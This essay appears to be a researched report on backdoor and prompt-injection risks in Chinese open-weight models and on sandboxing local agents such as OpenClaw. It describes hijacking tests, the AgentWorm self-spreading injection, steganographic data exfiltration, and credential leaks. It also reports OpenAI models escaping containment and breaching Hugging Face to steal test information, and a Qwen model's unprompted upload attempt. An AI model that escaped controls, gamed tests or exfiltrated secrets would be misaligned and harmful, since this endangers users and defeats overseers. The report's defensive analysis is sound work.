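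Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* objects that NIST tested no older American models, and argues that DeepSeek's weakness simply reflects less spending on safety training. CAISI's own 81 percent result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives this some support. The attacks were different, so the figure can't be compared with DeepSeek's, but it shows that a leading American model was easy to hijack less than a year before the report.

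The GLM-5.2 tests had a different imbalance. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' additional safeguards on and the Chinese models without any, because self-hosting users would run the Chinese models that way. This comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between two products, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

The DeepSeek figures are also out of date. They describe models from 2025, and resistance can change a lot between versions, as in the fall from 45 to 16 percent between two generations of Gemini. Newer results may be slow to arrive because, by November 2026, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has therefore published nothing on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that tried to upload a file to Beijing.

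### The evaluator's interest

CAISI is not a neutral laboratory. When it released its DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes working to ensure American dominance of international standards. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there.

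CAISI's measurements look more trustworthy than the rhetoric. If the agency wanted only to discredit Chinese models, it probably would not have published GLM-5.2's perfect record against public attacks or put its name to a competition in which a Google model had the highest failure rate. Its interest is more likely to affect which models it tests and which results it puts first. Advocates then take the conclusions further. In a commentary, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites CAISI's five reports on Chinese models and argues for tougher measures against their developers.

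### What the tests say about hidden behaviour

Hartford also objects, correctly, that NIST found no evidence of malicious behaviour by DeepSeek's models. The agents in the tests stole credentials because they followed the testers' hidden instructions. In a real attack, the credentials would go to whoever wrote the instructions, and nothing in the result suggests that DeepSeek would receive them.

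But the hijacking tests were unlikely to find such evidence, because they measure whether an agent carries out a task the tester injected. If a model had uploaded a file to its maker's server on its own initiative, the test would not have counted that as a hijack, and only someone reading the logs would have noticed. A backdoor triggered by a date or a folder name would have stayed inactive throughout. CAISI's mandate covers "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but its GLM-5.2 assessment describes no test for them. The assessment also did not check whether the model writes weaker code for some customers.

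A backdoored model and a clean one could easily get the same hijacking score, so a good score should barely change a buyer's estimate of the chance of a backdoor. A bad score doesn't point to a backdoor either, since weak safety training is enough to explain it. CAISI could learn more from its existing runs by searching the logs for connections the model made without an injected instruction, which is how Cohere caught Qwen.

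The score helps a buyer judge how risky it is to let a particular model read strangers' emails and web pages while it has access to credentials. The test is worth repeating on the exact model and agent software the buyer plans to use, because CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision and a home user may run a more heavily compressed copy. CAISI's additions to AgentDojo and the competition's test environment are free to download, but the competition's organisers have released only some of the attacks.

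## The congressional inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek soon became evidence in Congress. On 29 April 2026 two Republican House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, opened a joint investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. They first wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In their report of 20 November, they recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure.

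### Cursor's unnamed base model

Anysphere released a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The company advertised better results than leading American models at about a tenth of the running cost. It said in the announcement that it had further trained a base model, but did not name the base model.

A developer known as Fynn identified the model underlying Cursor's Composer 2 within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a local program and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released in January. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, then confirmed the origin, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention it "a miss". In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated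 Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the American hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

Fynn succeeded because Anysphere had left Kimi's name in the identifier. If Anysphere had changed the identifier, this method would have failed, and customers without the weights would have had to compare the two models' outputs instead.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, that the tool had more than a million daily users and more than 50,000 business customers. Cursor can read a whole project, including the code that controls who may log in and the code that fixes known vulnerabilities. The chairmen asked Anysphere for the results of any search for backdoors in the Chinese models it used, or its reasons for not looking.

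### From accusation to better questions

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said publicly that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". In its letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee warned of censorship, unsafe behaviour, and the exposure of data sent to a model through a remote service.

The chairmen's evidence of unsafe behaviour came from tests of DeepSeek. CAISI found that DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 percent for American models. The chairmen also cited CrowdStrike's finding that politically sensitive words made DeepSeek's code less secure. They concluded that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same censorship rules. That doesn't follow, since two developers can obey the same rule with very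 different training. Hirundo and Booz Allen later found gaps in Qwen3-Coder's code, but those findings concern coding, and Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service.

The chairmen were more careful in their July letter to DoorDash. The delivery company had announced that its internal code-review system sent harder tasks to an American model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. On DoorDash's own benchmark, this arrangement did better than the Claude models it replaced and cost less.

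By then, a White House official had accused Moonshot of running a covert platform for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Department of War had also listed Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, as a Chinese military company. The House Homeland Security Committee acknowledged in its letter to DoorDash that neither fact by itself shows that a model is compromised.

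The letter's questions were also more useful than those in April, and any company deciding whether to run a downloaded agent could use them. The chairmen asked where DoorDash had obtained each model, which hash it had checked, what tools and data the model could reach, and how quickly the company could replace it. They also asked about tests for insecure code, prompt injection and behaviour that depends on a trigger. Where DoorDash had not run a test, they asked whether it had relied on somebody else's, accepted the risk or used another control.

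### What the companies answered

All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb said it ran customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb also said its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

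DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 Chinese model families into use, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of the other uses to different models almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

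IANS's report and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cover the companies' answers on hosting, cost and replacement. Neither mentions a company auditing its model's weights for backdoors, although the chairmen had asked all three companies about such tests.

### The report of 20 November

The 50-page report "Beijing's AI Playbook", by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee, draws on the companies' answers, classified briefings, closed meetings with industry and federal agencies, and published research. It also has a classified annex.

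The chairmen made five main findings:

- American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for price, customisation and performance, and American developers offer no competitive open-weight alternative.
- Chinese developers obtained much of their apparent progress by distilling American models.
- Beijing promotes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.
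- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

About seven pages of the findings cover dependence, and about five cover the risks of the models themselves. As evidence of those risks, the chairmen cited the research on insecure code and a test of the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. For about $4,400, testers had cut the share of harmful requests it refused from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

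### Separate risks under one name

When the investigation opened, Moolenaar said that the companies' Chinese models were products of a censorship regime, introduced "hidden vulnerabilities" and could let customer data reach the Chinese government. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) contains all three concerns in a single statement, but they are different problems that need different remedies.

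| Concern | Example | Does running the weights on your own servers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent to Chinese servers | DeepSeek's website and app | Yes, it removes the routine transfer |
| Censorship | Answers that repeat Communist Party positions | No, but retraining may reduce it |
| Dependence | DoorDash's six-month estimate | Partly, because the existing copy keeps working |
| Use by attackers | Break-ins at South Korean banks | No |
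| Hidden behaviour | A planted command that steals credentials | No, unless other controls block the command |

The Select Committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek was mainly about data. CyberScoop quotes its conclusion that DeepSeek's website and app were a "direct channel" for gathering intelligence on Americans. Questions typed into that website go to DeepSeek, but questions to Airbnb's assistant don't go to Alibaba, because the assistant's copy of Qwen runs on an American provider's servers. In November, IANS reported, the committees accepted that American hosting makes user data much less likely to go straight to China.

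Companies can become dependent on Chinese models even if the models have no hidden behaviour. CNAS (2026) distinguishes direct use of AI systems by the Chinese state from dependence that can develop "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The House chairmen point out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company can keep running the version it has, but it may lose access to better ones.

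The South Korean case is about what attackers can do with a capable model. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A bank that had never used DeepSeek would have been just as exposed.

### Could Beijing order a backdoor?

In their case against Chinese weights, the chairmen claim that Chinese law can force a developer to help the state, that the developer could plant a hidden behaviour, and that buyers could not detect it. They also claim that the models are reaching sensitive systems and would be slow to remove. The case for a planted backdoor depends on the first three claims, while the last two affect how much damage a backdoor could do.

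There is good evidence that the Chinese state could demand help from companies. The letter to Airbnb quotes the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". The same article of the law requires them to keep secret what they learn about that work. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires companies to give the police technical support.

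Both laws impose broad duties to assist, and neither mentions altering a product. The April letters cite no case of Beijing ordering a developer to change a model's weights. But such an order would be secret, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that none exists. China also openly regulates what its models produce, under rules issued in 2023, and developers train their models to comply. Planting a backdoor on Beijing's orders would be a much more serious step, but it would use the same kind of access to training.

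American companies also have to obey court orders and intelligence laws, so a buyer in Brazil or India could raise a similar concern about American models. The US government distinguishes the two cases because it regards China as an adversary. The strength of the argument therefore depends on who the buyer is and whose orders they fear.

### Why a developer might refuse, and why it might not

SilentCall showed that planting a backdoor is technically easy for a developer. A commercial developer would have strong reasons not to, because discovery could destroy its foreign business and damage trust in every other Chinese model. It also couldn't recall the weights once people had downloaded them, so anyone who kept a copy could study it years later with better tools.

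Several things weaken this deterrent. A backdoor can look like an accident of training, as the argument over Qwen's attempted upload showed, so a developer could perhaps deny it. A narrow trigger could limit the backdoor to a few targets and make discovery unlikely. The chairmen also say that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. A company that depends on the state may care less about losing customers, and may not be free to refuse its demands. Still, the report describes global adoption of Chinese models as one of Beijing's aims. Using a backdoor would put that at risk, so the state has its own reason for restraint. Using one would make most sense against a very valuable target or in a crisis.

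The Chinese military uses some of these models too. The committees found a July tender for a military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek, and a separate project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. Large American companies use some of the same model families. A backdoor in these models would therefore endanger China's own forces, unless it reacted only to something like the name of an American company or the military received different copies.

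Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a backdoor that a state planted in released weights. Neither Qwen's upload attempt nor the gaps in code security are good evidence of one, and CAISI did not look for one in its hijacking tests. The classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but a company that cannot read it cannot tell.

This absence should reassure a buyer more about crude backdoors than careful ones. Millions of people have downloaded these models, so someone would probably have noticed a crude backdoor that fired often, but a careful one with a rare trigger could have gone unnoticed.

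### Would a buyer notice?

A buyer is unlikely to find a well-hidden trigger before using the model, and turning off an unknown backdoor is also hard. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to suppress the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. Without knowledge of the trigger, their method worked no better than random pushes.

A company can avoid some of this problem by running the model on a closed network, where a payload that uploads files to an outside server would fail. This is a strong answer to fears of spying, and the committees partly concede it in their finding about American hosting. But an American server with an internet connection is not on a closed network, and it can still send a file to China if an agent generates the command and nothing blocks it.

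A closed network also doesn't prevent attacks that need no connection, such as deleting files on a certain date or weakening code that Cursor's customers later release.

American models can also contain hidden behaviour, from poisoned web text or accidents in training. An American buyer has more recourse against a domestic developer, because courts can make the developer hand over records and customers can sue it, but this mostly helps after something has gone wrong. A buyer who tests only Chinese models, or confines only Chinese agents, assumes that all the danger comes from deliberate acts by one government.

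### Which systems the models have reached

Chinese models are in American products beyond those of the three companies under investigation. The news and data company Thomson Reuters uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs on its own infrastructure. A legal model from the company Harvey is built on Kimi, according to Luria. Reuters reported in September that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, were all Chinese.

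The overall scale of Chinese model use is less certain. The chairmen's letter to Anysphere repeats an estimate, taken from a post on the blogging site Medium, that Chinese models grew from 1 percent of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later. Spending data points to a smaller change. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that among customers of the payments company Ramp, 6.1 percent of those that paid for AI in July paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 percent in January. That figure includes users of American open models and leaves out companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, so it could overstate or understate the use of Chinese models.

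Widespread use also doesn't mean that the models have access to sensitive systems. A model that summarises support calls can expose personal information if the system it runs in lets data out, and a bad summary can mislead an employee. But it can't run commands or access cloud accounts, as a coding agent with a shell and a cloud access key can. Cursor, which works inside other companies' code, is a better example for the committees' case than the public regulation search, even though a government ran the search.

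### How long removal would take

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

DoorDash's answer suggests that models are usually easier to replace than Huawei equipment. Nobody has to remove hardware from towers, and a company can often send the same prompts to another model the same day. Models that a company has fine-tuned on its own data or built into a larger system are harder to replace, but even for these, DoorDash's longest estimate was six months, compared with the years that the chairmen described for Huawei.

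They have a stronger case that the models are hard to find. A radio on a mast has a location and a maker's label, but a company can download a model, retrain it and sell it under another name. The time needed to replace a model matters less if the buyer doesn't know it is there. Without Fynn's discovery, a Cursor customer that wanted to remove Kimi might not have known it was using the model.

### Do the recommendations follow?

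The report makes 12 recommendations, and Smalley (2026) lists the main ones in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, a bill of materials for AI and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems and allow a narrow set of waivers.

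A small chance of a backdoor can justify a ban for some uses and not for others. Suppose a Chinese model saves a company $1 million a year compared with an American one. If a backdoor would cost the company $50 million, the saving exceeds the expected loss as long as the extra chance of that loss is below 2 percent a year. If the model helps run an electricity grid and the damage could reach $5 billion, the limit falls to 0.02 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to show that it is below 0.02 percent. It is therefore reasonable to exclude the models from a grid's controls even without a demonstrated backdoor, but the same reasoning does not justify removing them from every customer-service department.

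It also justifies strict limits on any other model in the same position, including an American one. A ban on Chinese models would not protect a grid operator from a poisoned American model. It would not prevent prompt injection either, because some American models are about as vulnerable to it as Chinese ones.

The rule would also need to define "Chinese model". Anysphere, an American company, did a lot of further training on Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says much the same about its version of Qwen. A ban would be easy to avoid unless it covered such products, but covering them would require evidence of which model each product was built on, which a bill of materials would help provide. This could soon matter to Anysphere's Cursor, because SpaceX, a large federal contractor, has bought Anysphere.

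Testing is the recommendation most relevant to hidden behaviour, but it requires an agency that can do it. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, has asked in a letter published by the committee's Democrats how the government plans to measure the risks of advanced Chinese weights while CAISI has no permanent director.

### When American models refused to help

In July 2026, after an automated agent broke into its systems, Hugging Face investigated with the help of a Chinese model, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, because American models had refused.

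An investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, so a model trained to reject requests about hacking may also reject requests from people defending against it. An open-weight model can help because its safeguards may be weaker or easier to remove, which is also what worries the committees. The investigator can also run it without sending stolen credentials or private logs to another company.

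The case shows that a buyer can get useful work from a model without trusting its developer very far. A model that explains a log needs to read the log but doesn't need permission to change the damaged systems, and a person can check its explanation against the recorded commands. A backdoor could still make the model overlook something, so important findings would need a second check.

A ban on Chinese models would leave some defenders worse off if there were no American open-weight alternative. The chairmen seem to have recognised this problem. On 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) described the need for an American open-weight strategy so that "cyber defenders" would not have to choose between restricted American models and capable Chinese ones.

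### What existing rules cover

Most early government restrictions targeted DeepSeek's app and online service. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The following month, Australia told its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. In July 2025, the Czech Republic barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's products but exempted open models that run locally without contacting the company's servers.

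Some American government departments have banned Chinese models, including DeepSeek, but companies remain free to use them, according to Slashdot, quoting CNBC. Alibaba's listing as a Chinese military company does not prohibit private use of its models or Moonshot's.

| Country | Who must comply | Apps and hosted services | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Departments with their own bans | Banned in those departments | Varies by department; legal for private companies |
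| Italy | DeepSeek | Data processing blocked | Not covered |
| Australia | Federal agencies | DeepSeek banned | Not named separately |
| Czech Republic | Public administration | DeepSeek banned | Allowed if local and cut off from DeepSeek |

The Czech rule distinguishes most clearly between sending data to a Chinese company and running that company's model weights. It deals well with the first problem, but a model that meets its conditions can still write insecure code or run a harmful command on the local machine. Italy's order has the same limit, because a data protection authority regulates how personal data is handled, not how a downloaded model behaves.

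Trump administration officials have discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The officials hope to discourage the practice without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. Under such a rule, Cursor's customers might have learned about Kimi on the day Composer 2 came out. They would still have had to decide how much of their code and how many of their credentials to let the model access.

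## Sandboxing a local agent, and whether it makes origin irrelevant

A user who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still limit what the agent can access. OpenClaw is a practical test of this approach because it spread quickly, runs with almost any model and has few limits unless the user adds them.

### What OpenClaw can reach

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025. It is free software that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The user can choose a closed model such as Claude or a downloaded one. In early 2026, when it was still called Clawdbot, it gained more than 85,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in a week, according to Unit 42's *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*. Unit 42 is the research arm of the security company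 Palo Alto Networks.

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, connects the chat apps to the model and holds the user's credentials. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default, and the agent runs commands on the Gateway's machine without asking the user. The agent can therefore do almost anything the user's account can, such as read private documents, delete files, install programs and contact any server. OpenClaw's developers say this default is intentional for an assistant with one trusted user, and warn that no set-up is "perfectly secure".

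OpenClaw also keeps session transcripts and many of its credentials in a folder in the user's home directory. Any program that can read the user's files, including any command the agent runs, can read these too. A backdoored agent could probably edit the transcripts, so they would be poor evidence after a theft.

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as "conservative", and they do limit who can contact the agent. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same computer, and a stranger who messages the agent usually gets a pairing code instead of an answer. But these settings don't help against a backdoor in the model, because the model itself generates the commands.

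### Security problems and the isolation OpenClaw now offers

Unit 42 reports that researchers soon found Gateways exposed to the internet, credentials stored as plain text and agents with excessive permissions. GitLab's vulnerability database includes flaws in OpenClaw's list of approved commands and in its limits on where add-ons could write files. Developers can patch flaws like these, but *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) focuses more on the basic design. It calls agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default" because they process untrusted text, act on their own, install extensions and have privileged access to the system, all in the same loop.

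In an experiment called AgentWorm, which Matsuoka describes, researchers sent unmodified OpenClaw agents a message designed to make them store harmful instructions, act on them and pass them to other agents. The full attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials with five models. In tests of a written warning added to the agent's instructions, the success rate fell from 65 to 37 percent. Running the agent in a temporary sandbox lowered it to zero.

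The same researchers examined 82 OpenClaw configurations that people had published and found none with the sandbox on. If these were a random sample, probably no more than about 4 percent of all users would have it on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the result suggests that few users turn on a protection that is off by default.

OpenClaw can now run an agent's tools in a container, which separates them from the rest of the computer. The default container has no network connection, no administrator rights and a read-only system disk. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, commands inside it do not inherit access keys stored in the host's environment variables. For coding work, OpenClaw can also use temporary cloud machines that receive credentials valid for ten minutes, while the lasting transcript stays on the Gateway.

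OpenClaw's sandbox settings need some care. Its "non-main" mode sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but leaves the user's main chat on the host. A user can also mark tools as "elevated", which lets them run commands outside the sandbox. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows which rules apply.

### What each layer of confinement stops

A sandbox can combine several protections, and each leaves a different gap.

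| Layer | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine | Commands reaching the rest of the computer | Damage to folders the user shares with the agent |
| Restricted files | Reading keys and private documents | Leaks of the files the agent needs |
| Egress allow-list | Connections to servers not on the list | Uploads through a service on the list |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen key after it expires | Use of the key before then |
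| Approval of risky actions | Actions a person recognises as harmful | Approval without reading |
| Logs kept outside the agent | Tampering with the record | Harm before anyone reads it |

A container shares its host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which usually makes it harder to break out of but slower to start. Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and keeps the user's credentials outside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that credentials cannot be stolen from a sandbox that never contained them, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker.

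Cowork can open a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete. These settings limit damage to the files but don't prevent leaks, because an agent that can read a file could send it elsewhere if it has network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an agent could upload the user's login keys, and without file limits, it could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access.

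Short-lived credentials give limited protection against a backdoor like SilentCall's. That agent attempted its upload on nearly every request after the chosen date. If the upload got through, the attacker would receive a fresh key each time the user gave the agent work. The ten-minute limit would help once the user stopped the agent, because the last stolen key would soon expire. Limiting what the key can do matters more, since a key that can only read one test database is of little use to a thief even while it works.

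Logs help only if somebody acts on them. They are also less useful when the agent does harm through a permitted service. Anthropic notes that if a malicious web page or tool result leads an agent to leak data this way, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### The argument that origin no longer matters

If a user confines an agent well, it may seem unnecessary to ask who made its model. The argument has four premises:

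1. A model can do harm only through the actions its agent takes.
2. Every action crosses a boundary that the user controls.
3. The boundary holds.
4. The agent is still useful inside the boundary.

If all four are true, a backdoored model can do no more harm than a clean one, and the user gains nothing by knowing where the model came from. Usefulness matters because people tend to switch off a boundary that keeps the agent from doing its job.

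### Harm through permitted output

A model can do harm without taking any forbidden action. The flawed code that Hirundo and others found would leave the sandbox with the user's permission. A biased report or a wrong answer can also do harm when someone acts on it.

Ordinary text can even carry stolen secrets. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which researchers trained models to hide 32 bits of secret data in normal-looking answers. The receiver recovered the data with 87 percent accuracy, or more than 97 percent when it could compare three answers. At that rate, a 240-bit access key would take eight answers. The model would need access to the key, and the attacker would need to see the answers, for example because the user published them.

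### Actions that bypass the boundary

Making every action cross the sandbox boundary is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, covers only shell commands. The agent's file tools, connections to outside tools and automatically triggered scripts run outside it, though they may have other controls.

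Protections can also fail if code runs before they take effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust its folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before processing the folder's settings.

Anthropic also learned that the virtual machine and other established isolation tools were dependable, but the network traffic filter it had written itself failed. A home user who writes a small filter for a local agent can expect the same problem.

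### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model used only internally.

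The models were trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. Matsuoka reports that no person directed the individual steps and that the case did not involve a hidden backdoor.

The break-in shows that a boundary can fail even when a leading AI company runs it. But it was an extreme case, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) observes that models can carry out such complex operations more easily without those safeguards. A small model asked to repair a backup script is much less likely to do anything similar.

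A simple backdoor is also easier to contain than a capable model that keeps looking for ways to finish a task. SilentCall's payload was one fixed command, with no planted alternative if a sandbox blocked it. OpenAI's models could try one approach after another. How strong a sandbox needs to be therefore depends heavily on the model's abilities and its task, and the model's origin is a poor guide to either.

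Sometimes the boundary is missing altogether. After the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs and found six in which models had compromised the systems of real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with a partner, the models had internet access, although they had been told they didn't. That is only about one run in 23,500, but a similar mistake could happen on a home computer, where a user may believe the network is off without trying to connect from inside the sandbox.

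OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. Its report lists stronger network protections, more confined execution, regular automated security tests and better monitoring among the changes it made afterwards.

### What a useful agent needs

An agent can usually do more when it has more access. In OpenClaw's default container, package installs fail because there is no network. The container also lacks Node, which many JavaScript projects need. A user can solve both problems safely by building a container with the necessary software and running it offline, but this takes time, and a new project may need different packages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because the user has to configure each new capability.

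Many tasks also need a network connection while the agent works. An agent that manages email has to reach the mail server and log in. The user can block all other servers, but the agent can still do whatever the mail server allows, including emailing the user's files to a stranger.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so they were on its allow-list. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The network filter let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials, and it now recommends treating each allow-listed address as permission to use everything the service offers.

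A downloaded model can have a shorter allow-list than Cowork, which can't work without contacting Anthropic. The downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware and needs no connection to its developer, so for some tasks its allow-list can be empty.

Giving the agent broad access and asking a person to approve each risky action works poorly. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones people let through. But a person who has approved dozens of normal commands can easily approve a harmful one out of habit.

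A sandbox can reduce how often an agent asks the user for permission. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely within file and network limits, permission requests fell by 84 percent. A user who previously saw 100 a day would see 16, few enough to read properly. Anthropic later added software that reviews actions automatically. It misses about 17 percent of cases in which the agent goes further than the user intended.

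Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but it acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

### The same limits for every model

An obvious reply is that these problems apply to models from every country and company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate.

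A test at Anthropic also shows that a trusted maker is little guarantee of safety. In February 2026, one of the company's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had no reason to treat it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have reliably prevented the leak. The same limits would have stopped SilentCall's upload.

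CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek support the same conclusion. Matsuoka gives separate figures for gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that has downloadable weights. The table shows how often each model attempted the injected task, including attempts that the tools prevented it from finishing.

| Injected task | DeepSeek R1-0528 | gpt-oss | Closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send out login credentials | 37% | 27% | 4% |
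| Send phishing emails | 48% | 48% | 3% |
| Download or run malware | 49% | 28% | 4% |

DeepSeek did worse than gpt-oss on two of the three tasks, but the gap between gpt-oss and the closed models was larger. Someone who switched from DeepSeek to gpt-oss because it is American would still need a sandbox. Unit 42 advises companies to treat every agent as a potentially rogue employee. OpenAI says it uses sandboxes, automatic review, separate identities for agents and monitoring when it runs agents like OpenClaw.

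Users therefore need a sandbox wherever a model comes from, but the risk that remains inside the sandbox still depends on the model's origin. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a model from an unknown account has a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor that steals credentials, and a model from a well-known developer has a 0.1 percent chance. Suppose also that the theft would cost the user $1 million and that a sandbox would stop it 95 percent of the time.

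| | Expected loss without a sandbox | Expected loss with a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown account | $10,000 | $500 |
| Well-known developer | $1,000 | $50 |
| Difference | $9,000 | $450 |

The unknown account's model is ten times as risky with or without the sandbox, but the sandbox reduces the benefit of choosing the other model from $9,000 to $450. A better or cheaper model could easily be worth $450 to many users.

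The calculation assumes that the sandbox works equally well against both models, but it may not. A malicious publisher can study popular agent software and choose a payload that its usual settings allow, such as an upload to a service on most developers' allowlists. Harmful behavior learned accidentally in training would get through only by chance. Origin therefore matters more when the user fears a deliberate attack, especially one aimed at a company whose setup the attacker knows.

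### What the "Order 66" analysis concludes

Matsuoka, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, makes the most detailed case for confinement. His August 2026 analysis is named after Order 66, the *Star Wars* command that makes soldiers with hidden implants turn on their commanders. He asks what it would take for many AI agents to carry a dormant instruction and then delete their users' files on a common signal. Researchers have demonstrated the parts separately, but he found no public record of the whole sequence.

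For a hidden behaviour to leak data, he argues, five conditions have to hold at the same time:

- The agent has access to a secret.
- The trigger appears.
- The agent has the authority to act.
- The network offers a way out.
- Someone on the other end can receive or decode the data.

Removing any one of these prevents the leak. A user usually can't control the trigger or the attacker's server, but can control the agent's secrets, permissions and network access. Doing so doesn't require knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

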